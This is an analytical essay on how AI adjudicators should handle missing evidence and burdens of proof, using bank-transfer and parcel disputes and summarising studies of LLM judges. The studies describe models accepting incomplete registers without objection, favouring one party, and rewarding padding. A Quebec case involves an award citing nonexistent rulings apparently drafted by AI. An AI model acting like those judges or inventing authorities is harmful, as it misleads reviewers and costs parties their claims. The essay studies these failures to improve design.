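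The pattern persisted when Min and colleagues gave the models lists of real research papers and asked whether a phrase appeared in any title across two collections. When Haiku was given an explanation of the rule and reasoned step by step, it was right every time it saw both complete collections and 98% of the time when it saw only one. But when it saw an incomplete selection from both, it correctly answered "unknown" only 28% of the time.

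Treating a partial record as complete helps whichever party the missing entry would have hurt. It helps the bank if a partial login history shows no unfamiliar device, and it helps a customer who says she never received a fraud warning if a partial message history shows none. The bank has more opportunity to benefit because it controls both histories and decides what to extract and how to label it.

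### An official record against other evidence

An incomplete record can also lead a model to disregard good evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested "LLM judges", which are language models that check or score text, usually another system's answers. The judges had to notice when an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced.

The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both standards. In some versions they also received a line from a register of replacements. The researchers deleted half of the register's 48 entries, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 mistakes each judge caught.

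| Judge | With the documents only | With the documents and the incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every judge did better without the register. Changing the register's wording from "in force" to the literally true "no replacement recorded" did not help. In most of the missed cases, the judge raised no objection, so a person reviewing its answer would have seen no sign of a conflict.

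When warned that the register might be incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught most of the mistakes they had stopped catching, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant. Describing the entry as an unverified note had a similar effect. Gemma again caught at most 5 of the 13 mistakes it had stopped catching. The judges that improved also raised more false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. When the register was correct, they caught nearly every mistake, so ignoring official records would also have a drawback.

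This was a small test with no disputing parties, but its structure resembles a common kind of dispute. A bank's system might show "no fraud indicators recorded" while the customer's phone bill and the location of the transfer suggest fraud. If a model gives the bank's entry too much weight, the customer could lose even though her evidence is in the file.

A model's account of a case can also omit evidence that is in the file. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested 13 models on 1,414 true-or-false items based on Korean court work. Some items tested whether a model would accept a summary or other statement that left out something legally important. The models did worst on these items, with an average F1 score of 0.450. A perfect F1 score is 1, and both missed errors and false alarms lower it. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 0.533 on omissions but 0.933 on invented facts.

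In one case, a model accepted a summary that correctly called a contract void but left out the evidence for that conclusion. An arbitrator or benefits referee given such a draft could approve it without knowing that anything was missing. However, the models had to answer very briefly and might have done better with room to reason. The benchmark also tested only whether models accepted omissions, not how often they left out evidence in their own drafts.

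### Does the party with more paper win?

A bank can file long statements and cite its own policies, while a customer may write only a few sentences. If AI adjudicators reward length or an appearance of authority, they could favour the bank even when its extra pages prove nothing. Two studies from July 2026 are relevant, although neither tested litigants.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added harmless padding to answers that AI judges were comparing. Their measure of bias towards length was 0.547 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the more capable MiniMax models. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of MiniMax's. Order could also affect the verdicts of an AI adjudicator that always reads the complaint before the reply.

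Taking a vote among the smallest model's five answers to each comparison raised its accuracy only from 46% to 48%, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models score answers from 1 to 10, then changed features of the answers that were unrelated to quality. Adding length or academic-looking citations made little difference to the scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, their figures imply an average gain of about 0.16 points for added length and 0.02 for citations.

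Unfavourable signals had a larger effect. A note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered Llama's score by an average of 1.56 points. GPT-4.1 was less sensitive, losing an average of 0.36 points across all the unfavourable signals. In a bank dispute, the greater danger may therefore be a note that two employees have already rejected the claim or that software has flagged the customer, though nobody appears to have tested this directly.

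These results only weakly support the idea that the party with more paperwork wins. But they concern padding and decorative citations, not selective evidence, so they do not show that a model would detect a bank's omission of the only suspicious login from its records.

### A lean towards complainants

Some models favour one side regardless of the case. In *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) asked three small models to identify the stronger party in 351 domain name disputes, in which a trademark owner complains that somebody else has registered a similar name. The complainant had won two thirds of the real cases.

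Mistral-7B chose the complainant in all but two disputes. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B leaned the same way less strongly. Even in the best-performing setup, where Llama assessed each argument before choosing, Llama identified only 31% of the disputes that the other side had won. Mistral was still right about 67% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that always picked the complainant, so its accuracy alone would not have revealed the bias.

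The lean is striking because the policy that governs most domain-name disputes puts the burden of proof on the complainant. But the study included only cases in which the person who registered the name had filed a defence, so it doesn't show what the models do when one side is silent. The models also read AI-written summaries of the original decisions, and those summaries may have reflected the human decision-maker's view of the case. The researchers reported no similar lean in a second set of cases, 104 car insurance disputes, where a majority vote of the three models identified the winner up to 80% of the time.

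Sonnet 4.5 mostly ruled against claimants in Colorado, while these models mostly ruled for complainants. Which side a model favors therefore seems to depend on the model and the type of case. Neither test included company size, so neither is evidence that models favor the more powerful party.

### No direct test of burden rules

An AI system has to recognise that a fact is unproven before it can apply a burden rule. Linna and Linna doubt that current models can do this reliably, because the confidence models express often doesn't match their accuracy. The Colorado study tests whether AI can recognise unproven facts. SPEC can report that a deciding fact is missing, but if the employer never supplies it, someone still has to apply a burden of proof.

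As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether models apply burden-of-proof rules correctly. A direct test would give a model the same incomplete file several times, change only which party had the burden, and check whether the result changed as the rule required. No comparable tests of standards of proof or adverse inferences appear to exist either.

These studies also do not cover the strongest models now available. DRAssist used small models that were already dated in 2025, and developers have since released more capable successors to the systems in the Colorado study. Even the models in the November test by Shah and colleagues are no longer the latest. The error rates should therefore not be read as estimates for a new system.

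Greater capability may reduce some of these errors. The larger fact-checking model decided fewer claims without evidence, and the stronger judges were less sensitive to padding. But *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites research in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best result when it had only the documents, but its result fell the most when it also received the incomplete register.

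## Who should set the default, and by what criteria?

If a law says who must prove a fact, an AI adjudicator has to apply that law, whatever its developer or the record holder would prefer. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, for example, puts the burden of persuasion on the bank in disputes over American consumers' debit cards. A default needs to be chosen only where the law is silent or leaves details open, such as how much a customer must show before the bank has to answer.

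Contracts and the rules of dispute bodies fill some of these gaps. Under one such rule, a platform that sends no content can lose at Appeals Centre Europe. Whoever writes the AI system's instructions fills other gaps, sometimes by accident. The American Arbitration Association's AI tool works through a "prompt-driven interface", according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, so a prompt could determine who loses when the file is incomplete, even though the association's rules don't. If nobody writes a rule, the outcome depends on the model's own tendencies, as it did in the Colorado unemployment tests.

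A contract cannot override a mandatory law, and a prompt should not override the contract or the law. An AI adjudicator could easily get this order wrong, because it always has the prompt, usually has the contract and may never be given the statute.

### Contracts that move the burden

The European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993) protects consumers from unfair terms that a business wrote in advance. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights at the consumer's expense. The directive's annex of terms that may be unfair includes, at point 1(q), those that unduly restrict the evidence available to a consumer or give the consumer a burden of proof that the law puts on the other party. A clause requiring a bank customer to prove that she did not authorise a payment would fall under this point, since EU payment law puts the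 burden of proof on the bank.

Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, an unfair term does not bind the consumer, so an AI adjudicator that applied such a term from a bank's contract would be enforcing a rule with no legal effect. If a written term is ambiguous, the directive requires the reading that favours the consumer. That should help when a refund policy does not make clear who must prove authorisation.

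The protection has gaps. The list is only indicative, so a court still has to assess each term in context. A later European Union directive on financial services sold at a distance was stricter, treating as unfair any term that made the consumer prove whether the supplier had met its duties under that directive. Point 1(q) also does not help a consumer who would bear the burden under the ordinary rule anyway. A small merchant cannot rely on the earlier directive, because it protects only people acting outside their trade. Germany and some other countries, however, also control unfair terms between businesses.

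The directive's largest gap for AI adjudicators is that it covers contract terms, and it is unclear whether a prompt counts as one. A prompt instructing the system to refuse any claim without supporting documents could have the same effect as a forbidden clause, and no customer would read it.

### When the record holder runs or pays for the adjudicator

A bank can profit from a bad default without giving a dishonest answer in any single case. In the earlier example of 100 complaints, the bank paid nothing when customers lost for lack of evidence in the file. It paid 38 refunds, totaling $34,200, when it had to produce its logs or lose. A manager who compared the two prompts by cost would prefer the one that didn't require the logs, and might sincerely describe it as better at catching fraud.

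The EU directive's list addresses a similar conflict in point 1(m), which covers terms that let a seller decide whether its own goods match the contract. A clause that made the seller's AI adjudicator the final judge of complaints would come close to such a term.

Using an outside adjudicator reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it if one side chooses the adjudicator. Businesses usually write the arbitration clauses in consumer contracts and name the provider. Consumers have brought a proposed class action accusing the American Arbitration Association of monopolising consumer arbitration. The association has asked an Arizona federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that the consumers are trying to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into, according to Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*. For now, both sides must agree to use the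 association's AI tool. That safeguard would weaken if the association opened the tool to consumer disputes and businesses wrote advance consent into their standard terms.

The bias can also favour the weaker party. Social media users in the EU choose which certified body hears their dispute, and the platforms pay most of the cost, so a body could attract more cases by favouring users.

A default is easier to trust when whoever sets it has no stake in who wins. Legislatures and regulators come closest to this, although they act slowly and cannot foresee every kind of record. If a bank has to set its own default, it should at least publish the rule so that customers and regulators can object before a dispute arises. It could also ask whether it would accept the same rule if it were the customer, such as in a dispute with its cloud provider over usage logs that only the provider holds.

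### An award set aside in Quebec

An arbitrator who signs what a model wrote can unintentionally give up control of the default. In April 2026, a Canadian judge set aside an award after concluding that the arbitrator had delegated his decision to AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind.

The Quebec Superior Court case *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) arose from a care provider's claim against a Montreal health authority. The provider sought about C$1.2 million for residential care places that it said had been available but unpaid. Their agreement allowed 90 days to file a notice of disagreement, but the provider filed nearly three years after the authority's final refusal, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim as late.

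The arbitrator supported his reasoning with one article, three court decisions and one arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the four rulings did not exist. The health authority argued that the court needed expert evidence to conclude that AI was involved. Justice Martin Sheehan replied that the ordinary civil standard applied, and pointed out that the case numbers led to unrelated decisions. The judge had incomplete evidence, since only the arbitrator knew how he had written the award. The claimants kept the burden of proof and met it with circumstantial evidence.

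Sheehan could not overturn the award merely for being wrong, because Quebec courts may not re-examine the merits of an arbitration. He also rejected an argument that enforcing the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy. The problem was that the parties had agreed on a particular person to decide. In his view, writing reasons is part of deciding, because a judge often discovers that a first impression was wrong only when trying to justify it. He did not ban AI, and said that minor use, or an error on a less important point, might lead to a different result.

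Courts elsewhere may take notice because, as Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out, the Quebec provision closely mirrors the New York Convention and the UNCITRAL Model Law, which underlie much of the world's arbitration law. The claimant in *LaPaglia v. Valve* had also argued that outsourcing a decision to AI is like outsourcing it to another person, but Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* notes that the case was dismissed without testing that argument.

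People who opt in to the American Arbitration Association's tool are in a different position because they have agreed to an AI draft. The human arbitrator is still responsible for the award, according to the law firm Dechert.

The reasoning in the Quebec case extends to burdens of proof, although the case was not about them. Suppose a model drafts an award that rejects a claim because a log is missing, and the arbitrator signs it without noticing that the draft puts the burden on the claimant. The rule that decided the case then came from the model. This would be much harder to prove than an invented citation, because "The claimant has not provided sufficient evidence" is an ordinary sentence in an award and reads the same whether the rule behind it came from a person or a model. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect overreliance on AI without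 glaring errors such as invented citations.

### Keeping the burden on the claimant

Where the law leaves a choice, the simplest default is the ordinary rule that claimants prove their claims. It protects people from baseless accusations, and it is predictable because the adjudicator does not have to estimate who holds which records or how likely they are to have survived. An AI adjudicator could get those estimates wrong across thousands of files.

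Many people already accept rules like this in daily life. In *Evidentiary Rules for Administrative Hearings*, Wang and Cheng describe two "folk" rules: a shopper who loses the receipt may not get a refund, and a person who claims to have met a celebrity should have a photograph. They write about hearings before human judges at government agencies, where many people have no lawyer. They suggest that agencies announce in advance what evidence they expect, for example by telling workers to photograph the place where they were injured. A burden of proof is much fairer to a claimant who knew about it while she could still collect the evidence.

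But advance notice does not help with evidence that the claimant could never have collected. A bank customer who knows to keep her receipts still has no way to record a stranger logging in to her account. The ordinary rule also depends on who has to make the claim, and the stronger party can often decide who that is. A marketplace that holds back a seller's money makes the seller the claimant, even if the marketplace is the one alleging misconduct.

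Presumptions can add to the claimant's burden. Wang and Cheng support the "mailbox rule", under which courts presume that a properly addressed, stamped and posted letter arrived. In an unemployment case, the claimant would have to show that she never received a notice. This presumption is reasonable for the post because letters usually arrive, but it would have been a bad rule for MiDAS, Michigan's automated fraud system, which sent questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used.

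### Moving it after an initial showing

Another option is to put the burden on the record holder once the claimant has made an initial showing. The bank then cannot win by withholding its logs, and it does not have to answer unsupported complaints. The same rule would apply when the record holder makes the accusation, so Australia's Robodebt programme would have needed more than an averaged income before asking anyone for old payslips.

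The hard part is deciding how much the claimant must show. If the adjudicator asks for too much, she needs the other side's files to get started, as Mr Efobi did against Royal Mail. If it asks for too little, the requirement screens out almost nobody, especially now that a language model can write a detailed and consistent complaint in seconds. The adjudicator would do better to ask for details that a truthful claimant should know and that the records could later contradict, such as where she was and which devices she used on the day in question. A dishonest claimant would then have to commit to a story before seeing the logs.

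Even with a well-judged initial showing, the rule can penalize record holders for gaps that are not their fault. A bank that lost its logs in a flood would have to refund people who made their own transfers. Limiting the rule to records that should still exist makes such cases rarer, but some unfairness will remain. The rule can also fail to produce evidence, as it largely did when social media platforms could ignore the decisions against them.

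### Having the adjudicator look for the evidence

An adjudicator could instead seek the evidence itself and rely on fixed burdens as little as possible. Customers would then not need to know which records to ask for. An AI adjudicator might do this with little effort, since it can read thousands of log entries and send a follow-up question within minutes. HMRC, the British tax authority, suspended parents' child benefit and later cleared more than 5,000 of them by checking payroll records it could have checked before suspending the payments.

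Wang and Cheng make a related case for neutral experts. When each side hires its own expert, the judge often has to choose between two qualified people who disagree. An agency that hears the same kind of dispute repeatedly can get to know good neutral experts, or employ some. In a bank dispute, a neutral security expert could explain what a device log can and cannot prove. However, American courts rarely appoint experts, partly because judges struggle to find suitable ones and worry about upsetting the balance between the parties. An adjudicator that works out a customer's best argument for her may likewise seem biased against the bank.

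Case-by-case discretion can also produce inconsistent results. Wang and Cheng asked administrative judges at a 2023 conference whether they would rather let parties present all available evidence, regardless of the formal rules. The judges split almost evenly, 47% in favour and 53% against. The question was about admitting evidence rather than assigning burdens, but a similar worry applies. If an AI adjudicator decides anew in each case how to treat a missing log, two customers with nearly identical files could get opposite answers.

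Some default is still necessary because a search cannot find a record that nobody kept. In German administrative cases, the agency often has to set out the relevant facts. If the facts remain unclear, the applicant wins when a refusal would infringe a constitutionally protected right, according to MTR Legal's *Legal Lexicon*. And if the bank owns the adjudicator, the adjudicator will search only where the bank allows.

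An adjudicator can reduce the conflict between these approaches by using them at different stages. It can look for the record first, then require the record holder to answer if it cannot get the record any other way. It can keep the ordinary rule for facts that neither side was better placed to document.

### Choosing issue by issue

The right default depends more on the disputed fact than on the size of the parties. Some considerations mainly affect who should have to produce evidence, and others affect who should lose if the evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

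For the burden of production, the adjudicator should first ask who can get the record and at what cost. As in Hay and Spier's cost formula, the party who can produce it more cheaply should usually do so, unless the facts make it unlikely that this party would have anything to show. When neither party holds the record, the adjudicator should ask a third party who might, such as a courier or a telephone company, before penalising anyone.

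The adjudicator should also consider whether the record ought to exist, either because a law requires it or because similar businesses normally keep it. The standard should be what a well-run bank would keep, so that a bank gains nothing by deleting logs early. If no reasonable business would have kept the record, its absence should not count against anyone.

Privacy can limit what a party may send. A location log, for example, might reveal the movements of the customer's husband. Often the record holder can remove the irrelevant parts, or let the adjudicator see the log and give the customer a summary, although a summary is harder for her to contest. If the law does forbid disclosure, withholding the record should not count against the record holder. But the record holder should not then be able to win by relying on its own description of what the record shows.

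Because either party may fabricate evidence, it is better to ask for evidence that someone else can check, such as a courier's delivery scan rather than a screenshot from either party. Demanding more evidence that nobody can check mostly helps whichever party is better at forging it.

The burden of persuasion depends more on how common false claims are and which mistake does more harm. Suppose again that 40 of every 100 complaints are truthful and the file is empty. Refusing all of them wrongs 40 customers, while refunding all of them pays 60 false claims. If both mistakes are equally bad, refusal does less harm. If wrongly refusing a customer is *k* times as bad as wrongly paying one, a refund does less harm whenever

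*probability that the claim is truthful > 1 / (1 + k).*

When *k* is 1.5, the threshold is 40%, which equals the share of truthful claims in this example. If a wrongful refusal is bad enough to raise *k* above 1.5, the bank should pay.

The estimate of false claims used in this calculation often comes from the record holder, which benefits from a high one. The actual rate can rise once people learn that a claim is easy to win. The value of *k* is also hard to quantify. A customer who loses $900 may miss her rent, while a large bank will hardly notice the same sum. A mistake is worse if nobody can undo it. A bank that finds the log a week after paying a refund can try to recover the money, though the customer may have spent it, but a customer who was wrongly refused may never learn that the log existed.

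A mistake in the smaller party's favor can sometimes do more harm than a mistake against it. Wrongly closing an online seller's account can destroy a livelihood, but restoring the account of someone who threatens other users can endanger people outside the dispute.

### The $900 transfer

American and EU law already put most of the burden of persuasion on the bank when a consumer denies authorising a transfer, so the criteria mainly determine which party should provide which evidence.

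The customer should identify the transfer, say that she did not make it, and answer simple questions about where she was and which devices she used. She can do this at no cost. The bank should then produce the device, login and location logs. Retrieving them costs the bank $5 but would cost the customer $60, and a well-run bank would still have them three weeks later. Privacy is a weak objection because most of the data are about her. The adjudicator should ask for the whole day's entries, because a single entry is easier to select or alter than a consistent sequence.

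The bank loses the issue if it sends nothing. It also loses if it sends everything and the logs still leave the adjudicator undecided, because it has the burden of persuasion. If no law had assigned that burden, the adjudicator would have to weigh the harm of wrongly refusing her against the harm of wrongly paying her. On these numbers, it should still rule for her if wrongly refusing her would be much worse.

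Suppose she says that a caller posing as the bank tricked her into revealing the passcode. Her phone holds the call history and any text messages, so she should produce those, and her telephone company could confirm that the call took place. If she has deleted these records, she may be unable to prove that the caller impersonated the bank, but that would not prove she was grossly negligent. Under the EU rules, the bank has to prove gross negligence with its own evidence.

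If the bank also wants to record that she lied, it should have to produce the evidence and persuade the adjudicator to a higher standard than the refund decision requires. A fraud marker can stay on a customer's record for years and is harder to reverse than a $900 payment. So she could lose the refund without the bank being entitled to call her dishonest.

### A parcel that only the buyer opened

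A two-person shop sells a $150 camera lens through an online marketplace. Tracking shows that the parcel arrived, but the buyer reports that the box contained only packing paper. The marketplace's AI adjudicator has to decide whether the shop must refund her. Although the shop is the business in this dispute, only the buyer saw the box opened.

The law may settle part of the dispute. In the EU, for example, a seller generally bears the risk of loss until the goods reach the consumer, so the shop would have to refund the buyer if someone stole the lens on the way. The adjudicator still has to find out whether the lens reached her.

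The shop should show that the parcel arrived, unless the marketplace sold the shop the postage label and already has the tracking data. In that case the marketplace should retrieve the data and not penalise the shop for failing to upload them. The shop should also show that it packed the lens. A photograph of the packing table is some evidence, but it could show a different parcel. The courier's recorded weight is more useful because neither the shop nor the buyer controls it.

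The buyer should photograph the box, label and packing material and keep them for inspection, since this takes her little effort and nobody else can do it. This evidence is limited, though, because a dishonest buyer could remove the lens and then photograph, or even return, the empty box. Returning the item is therefore a good way to check a claim that a cup arrived broken, but it doesn't help when the buyer says a lens never arrived.

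An example with invented numbers shows how much the courier's record could help. Suppose there are 200 complaints like this one, half of them truthful. The last recorded weight is too low in 70 of the truthful cases, because the lens was already missing, and in 5 of the false ones, because of faulty scales. The buyer is then telling the truth in 70 of the 75 cases with a low weight (93%), but in only 30 of the 125 with a normal weight (24%).

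If the box's weight was normal, the buyer should win only if wrongly refusing her would be more than about three times as bad as wrongly charging the shop. That is unlikely when $150 matters to both. So she should lose unless she can explain the weight, for instance by showing that the box contained a stone. Even that would not be conclusive, since she could have put the stone there herself.

If the courier recorded no weight, the evidence favors neither side. The shop should lose, because it could have paid for a service that weighs parcels, while the buyer couldn't have done anything before the box arrived. If the marketplace required the shop to use that courier, there is a good case for making the marketplace pay.

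The marketplace could improve the evidence by asking buyers of expensive items to photograph the sealed parcel before opening it, much as Wang and Cheng propose for injured workers. The photograph might show that someone had cut and replaced the tape, though it would not show the contents. The marketplace would have to tell buyers about the request when they order, and a buyer who forgets to take the photograph should not lose the dispute for that reason alone.

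| Disputed fact | Who should produce evidence | Who loses if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel arrived | The shop, or the marketplace if it has the tracking data | The shop |
| The shop packed the lens | The shop, with the courier's recorded weight if there is one | The shop |
| The lens was missing when the buyer opened the box | The buyer | The buyer if the recorded weight was normal; the shop if there was no recorded weight |
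| The buyer lied, so the marketplace may close her account | The marketplace | The marketplace |

The adjudicator should decide these issues in order. If the shop cannot show that the parcel arrived, the buyer is entitled to her refund without having to provide a photograph.

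## How can a burden rule be built into an AI adjudicator?

Existing designs can make an AI adjudicator stop when a fact is missing, but they rarely specify what it should do next. SPEC, the checklist method from Afane and colleagues, lists the missing facts but not which party should supply them or who loses if nobody does. This omission is reasonable in a tool that supports trained adjudicators, who know whom to call, but a bank's complaint system may have no such person.

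Linna and Linna suggest that a system could decline to answer when the model's confidence is low. That might help the system notice that an issue is unproven, but it does not determine which party then loses. They also note that confidence scores become less useful as answers get longer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) asks an AI judge "which party should prevail" and gives it no burden rule. That suits an experiment that supplies the facts, but if a log were missing from the file, the model would have to pick a winner by some rule of its own.

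### From claim to ruling

A fuller procedure could have seven steps:

1. Split the claim into factual issues, such as whether a customer authorised a transfer and whether she reported it on time.
2. For each issue, look up who must produce evidence, who loses if doubt remains, the standard of proof and the records that should exist. People should write these entries in advance for each type of dispute, following the law first and then criteria such as access and cost.
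3. Check the claimant's initial showing. If it falls short, tell her exactly what to add.
4. Ask the record holder for named records from a stated period, and ask it to confirm that they are complete.
5. Tell both parties how the issue will be decided if nothing more arrives.
6. Set a deadline, confirm that the request reached someone, and consider any reasons for not producing a record.
7. Apply a consequence that fits the reply, or pass the issue to a person.

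Nobody appears to have tested this whole sequence with an AI adjudicator, though courts and dispute bodies already use most of its parts. The fifth step follows Demougin and Fluet's proof that announcing a ruling in advance can lead the parties to produce the right evidence. The sixth step would have protected people in Michigan who lost because they never saw a questionnaire.

The table applies the procedure to one issue in the $900 dispute, three weeks after the transfer.

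| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Issue | Did the customer authorise the transfer? |
| Burden and standard | The bank must produce the logs and show that authorisation is more likely than not |
| Expected records | Device, login and location logs, which a well-run bank would still have |
| Initial showing | She identifies the transfer, denies making it and explains where she was |
| Request | All three logs for the whole day, within five business days |
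| Provisional ruling | The bank must refund $900 if it sends nothing |
| Reply | The device and login logs show her usual phone and the right passcode; the bank deleted the location log after a week |
| Consequence | The adjudicator treats the location as unfamiliar, finds the evidence evenly balanced and orders the refund |

The adjudicator assumes the phone was in an unfamiliar location so that the bank gains nothing by deleting logs early, not because routine deletion is good evidence of where the phone was.

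### Matching the consequence to the reply

A single penalty for every missing record would treat a flood like a cover-up. The consequence should depend on why the record is missing:

- If no well-run business would have kept the record, or the law forbids disclosing it, its absence counts against nobody. The adjudicator decides on the remaining evidence.
- If the holder lost a record it should have kept, the adjudicator resolves the specific point against the holder, which can still win on other evidence.
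- If the holder has the record and withholds it without a good reason, the adjudicator draws an adverse inference. It can also give less weight to other extracts from the same system.
- If the holder ignores a request that it received, the adjudicator makes a default decision on that issue.

In an all-or-nothing refund dispute, several of these can lead to the same payment. The differences matter more when the amount is uncertain or other issues remain. Under the *Mt. Clemens* rule, for example, an employer without proper time sheets might have to accept a worker's estimate of his hours, but not his claim that it promised him a bonus too.

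None of these consequences justifies a finding of dishonesty. If the customer does not reply, the adjudicator might close her complaint and let her reopen it later, where the law allows. A person should take over when the parties dispute why a record is missing, when someone may have altered a record, or when the bank wants to place a fraud marker on an account.

The reviewer needs to see which burden rule the draft applies so that she can check it. For example, the draft could say "the evidence is evenly balanced and the bank has the burden of persuasion" instead of "there is insufficient evidence."

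### Burdens as formal logic

Researchers in AI and law wrote burden rules as logic well before today's language models existed. In their logical models, arguments support or attack one another, and a program calculates which claims to accept.

These models help separate duties that people often confuse. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor, 2009) distinguishes the burdens of production and persuasion from a *tactical burden*, a party's practical need to add evidence because it would probably lose if the case ended now. The law assigns the first two, while the tactical burden can pass back and forth as evidence arrives. An adjudicator that announces a provisional ruling tells the parties who has the tactical burden.

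They also describe a *burden of contesting*. In Dutch and Italian civil procedure, a judge must accept a factual claim that the other side does not contest, even without evidence. SPEC accepts uncontradicted statements, which has a similar effect. In a dispute, this is fair only if the other party saw the statement and knew enough to challenge it.

Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, assign the burden of production by sorting the premises of an argument into three types. Suppose the bank argues that the customer authorised the transfer because it came from her phone:

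- An *ordinary premise* needs support from the start. The bank must show that the transfer came from her phone.
- An *assumption* stands until someone questions it. The bank need not show that its logging system worked unless she raises the point.
- An *exception* defeats the argument, but the other side must produce evidence for it. She would have to offer some evidence that a thief had her phone.

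Carneades sets the burden of persuasion separately, through the standard of proof for each claim. It does not set deadlines or determine when a dispute ends, so it would need to run inside a procedure like the one above.

### The same evidence with opposite results

Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, calculate an outcome in two stages. The first ignores the burden of persuasion and labels every argument accepted, rejected or undecided. The second changes only the undecided labels. If two opposing arguments are equally strong, the argument from the side with the burden is rejected and the other is accepted.

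Their method can be applied to the $900 dispute with two rules. Under the first, the bank must refund a transfer that a customer disputes. Under the second, the bank owes nothing if she authorised the transfer. The usual phone and correct passcode support authorisation, the unfamiliar location counts against it, and neither argument is stronger than the other.

| Claim | Before applying a burden | Bank must prove authorisation | Customer must prove she did not authorise it |
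|---|---|---|---|
| She authorised the transfer | Undecided | Rejected | Accepted |
| She did not authorise it | Undecided | Accepted | Rejected |
| The bank owes a refund | Undecided | Accepted | Rejected |

The evidence is identical in the last two columns, and only the burden has moved.

The burden of proof matters less when one argument is clearly stronger. *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation* (Prakken and Sartor, 2011) gives arguments about a doctor's negligence weights from 0 to 1. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the stronger argument wins whoever bears the burden. If both are 0.5, the court finds negligence when the doctor had to prove that she took care, as in Italian law. When the patient had to prove negligence, the question stays open and he has not established his claim.

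Prakken and Sartor represent a stricter standard of proof as a larger margin by which one argument must outweigh the other. The margin is zero in civil cases and 0.8 in their criminal example. A bank whose evidence weighed 0.7 against the customer's 0.3 would therefore win a refund dispute, but its margin of 0.4 would be too small to prove a crime. They use the numbers only as shorthand for judgements about the strength of arguments. Calegari and Sartor leave standards of proof to later work.

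The models also differ on whether a ruling based on the burden of proof should decide the uncertain facts behind it. Suppose a doctor fails to prove that she took care because it is unclear whether she followed medical guidelines. In one version of Calegari and Sartor's method, the court finds her negligent but leaves the guidelines question open. In another, it also concludes that she ignored them. The first version is safer for an AI adjudicator, because losing on the burden of proof should not create a factual finding that someone can use against the loser elsewhere.

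Sometimes the parties disagree about who has the burden. For example, the American debit-card rule protects consumers, so a bank might argue that the disputed account belongs to a business. *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion* (Prakken and Sartor, 2007) presents a logic for reasoning about how the burden is allocated. An adjudicator could decide the type of account first and refer that question to a person if the answer is unclear.

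None of these logics can calculate how strongly a phone bill contradicts a login record. They need that judgement as an input, which an AI adjudicator would probably get from a language model. If the model gives the bank's log too much weight, the case may be treated as too certain for the burden rule to apply, so even a correct rule can produce the wrong result.

### Program code or a prompt?

A developer can write the burden rule in ordinary program code or describe it in the model's prompt. Code applies the rule consistently, and an experiment with commercial contracts suggests that this can help. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) used a language model once to turn four contracts into fixed rules. For each new event, a small model chose the relevant clause and passed the facts to a program that applied it.

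The system was right in 99.5% of 400 test events, compared with 58% to 83% for larger models that reread the contract each time. On a transport contract with 76 possible decision states, the system was right 98% of the time and the larger models 22% to 46%. Most of the larger models' errors came from tracking the conditions incorrectly, such as using one tier's rate for a shipment in another tier, and almost none came from arithmetic. A model could similarly apply the burden of proof for gross negligence to the separate question of authorisation.

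Sójka and Kowalczyk work for the company that developed the system, which has an interest in a good result. The test also provides little evidence of how well the system would weigh conflicting accounts, because it concerned calculations and eligibility. Both of the system's errors came from the small language model, which once chose the wrong clause and once passed on incomplete facts. The second kind of error would be much more dangerous in disputes, where facts are often incomplete.

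Errors can also arise when the rules are written. PROLEG, a programming language for legal reasoning, records what each party alleges, admits and supports with evidence, and uses this to allocate the burden of proof, according to *KRAG Framework for Enhancing LLMs in the Legal Domain* (2024). In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a version of ChatGPT-5 drafted PROLEG rules from Article 6 of the GDPR. Legal experts found that the draft included the requirement that people can withdraw consent but left out the requirement that a request for consent be clear and distinguishable from other matters. The study does not give an overall error rate, but a lawyer should check the rules for omissions like this before anyone uses them.

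A mistake in code also recurs in every case the code covers. Michigan's MiDAS wrongly accused so many people partly because it applied its fixed rules consistently. Linna and Linna add that codifying a complex area of law, with all its exceptions, is an enormous task. Writing a burden table for one kind of bank dispute is a much smaller task, though the table still needs updating. Sójka and Kowalczyk's system stores the dates on which each clause is valid and uses the version in force when the event happened. A European bank will need something similar when the new payment rules take effect.

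Prompts are easier to write and can handle facts that no programmer expected, but they are less predictable. Linna and Linna warn that small wording changes can greatly alter the result, and that different models can respond differently to the same prompt. No one has published a test of burden rules, so a developer cannot assume that a model will follow a burden rule in its prompt.

Keeping the wording fixed may reduce accuracy only a little. SPEC normally generates new instructions for each question. When Afane and colleagues used the same templates for every question, its overall accuracy fell from 89% to 84%. A fixed prompt is also easier for a lawyer to review.

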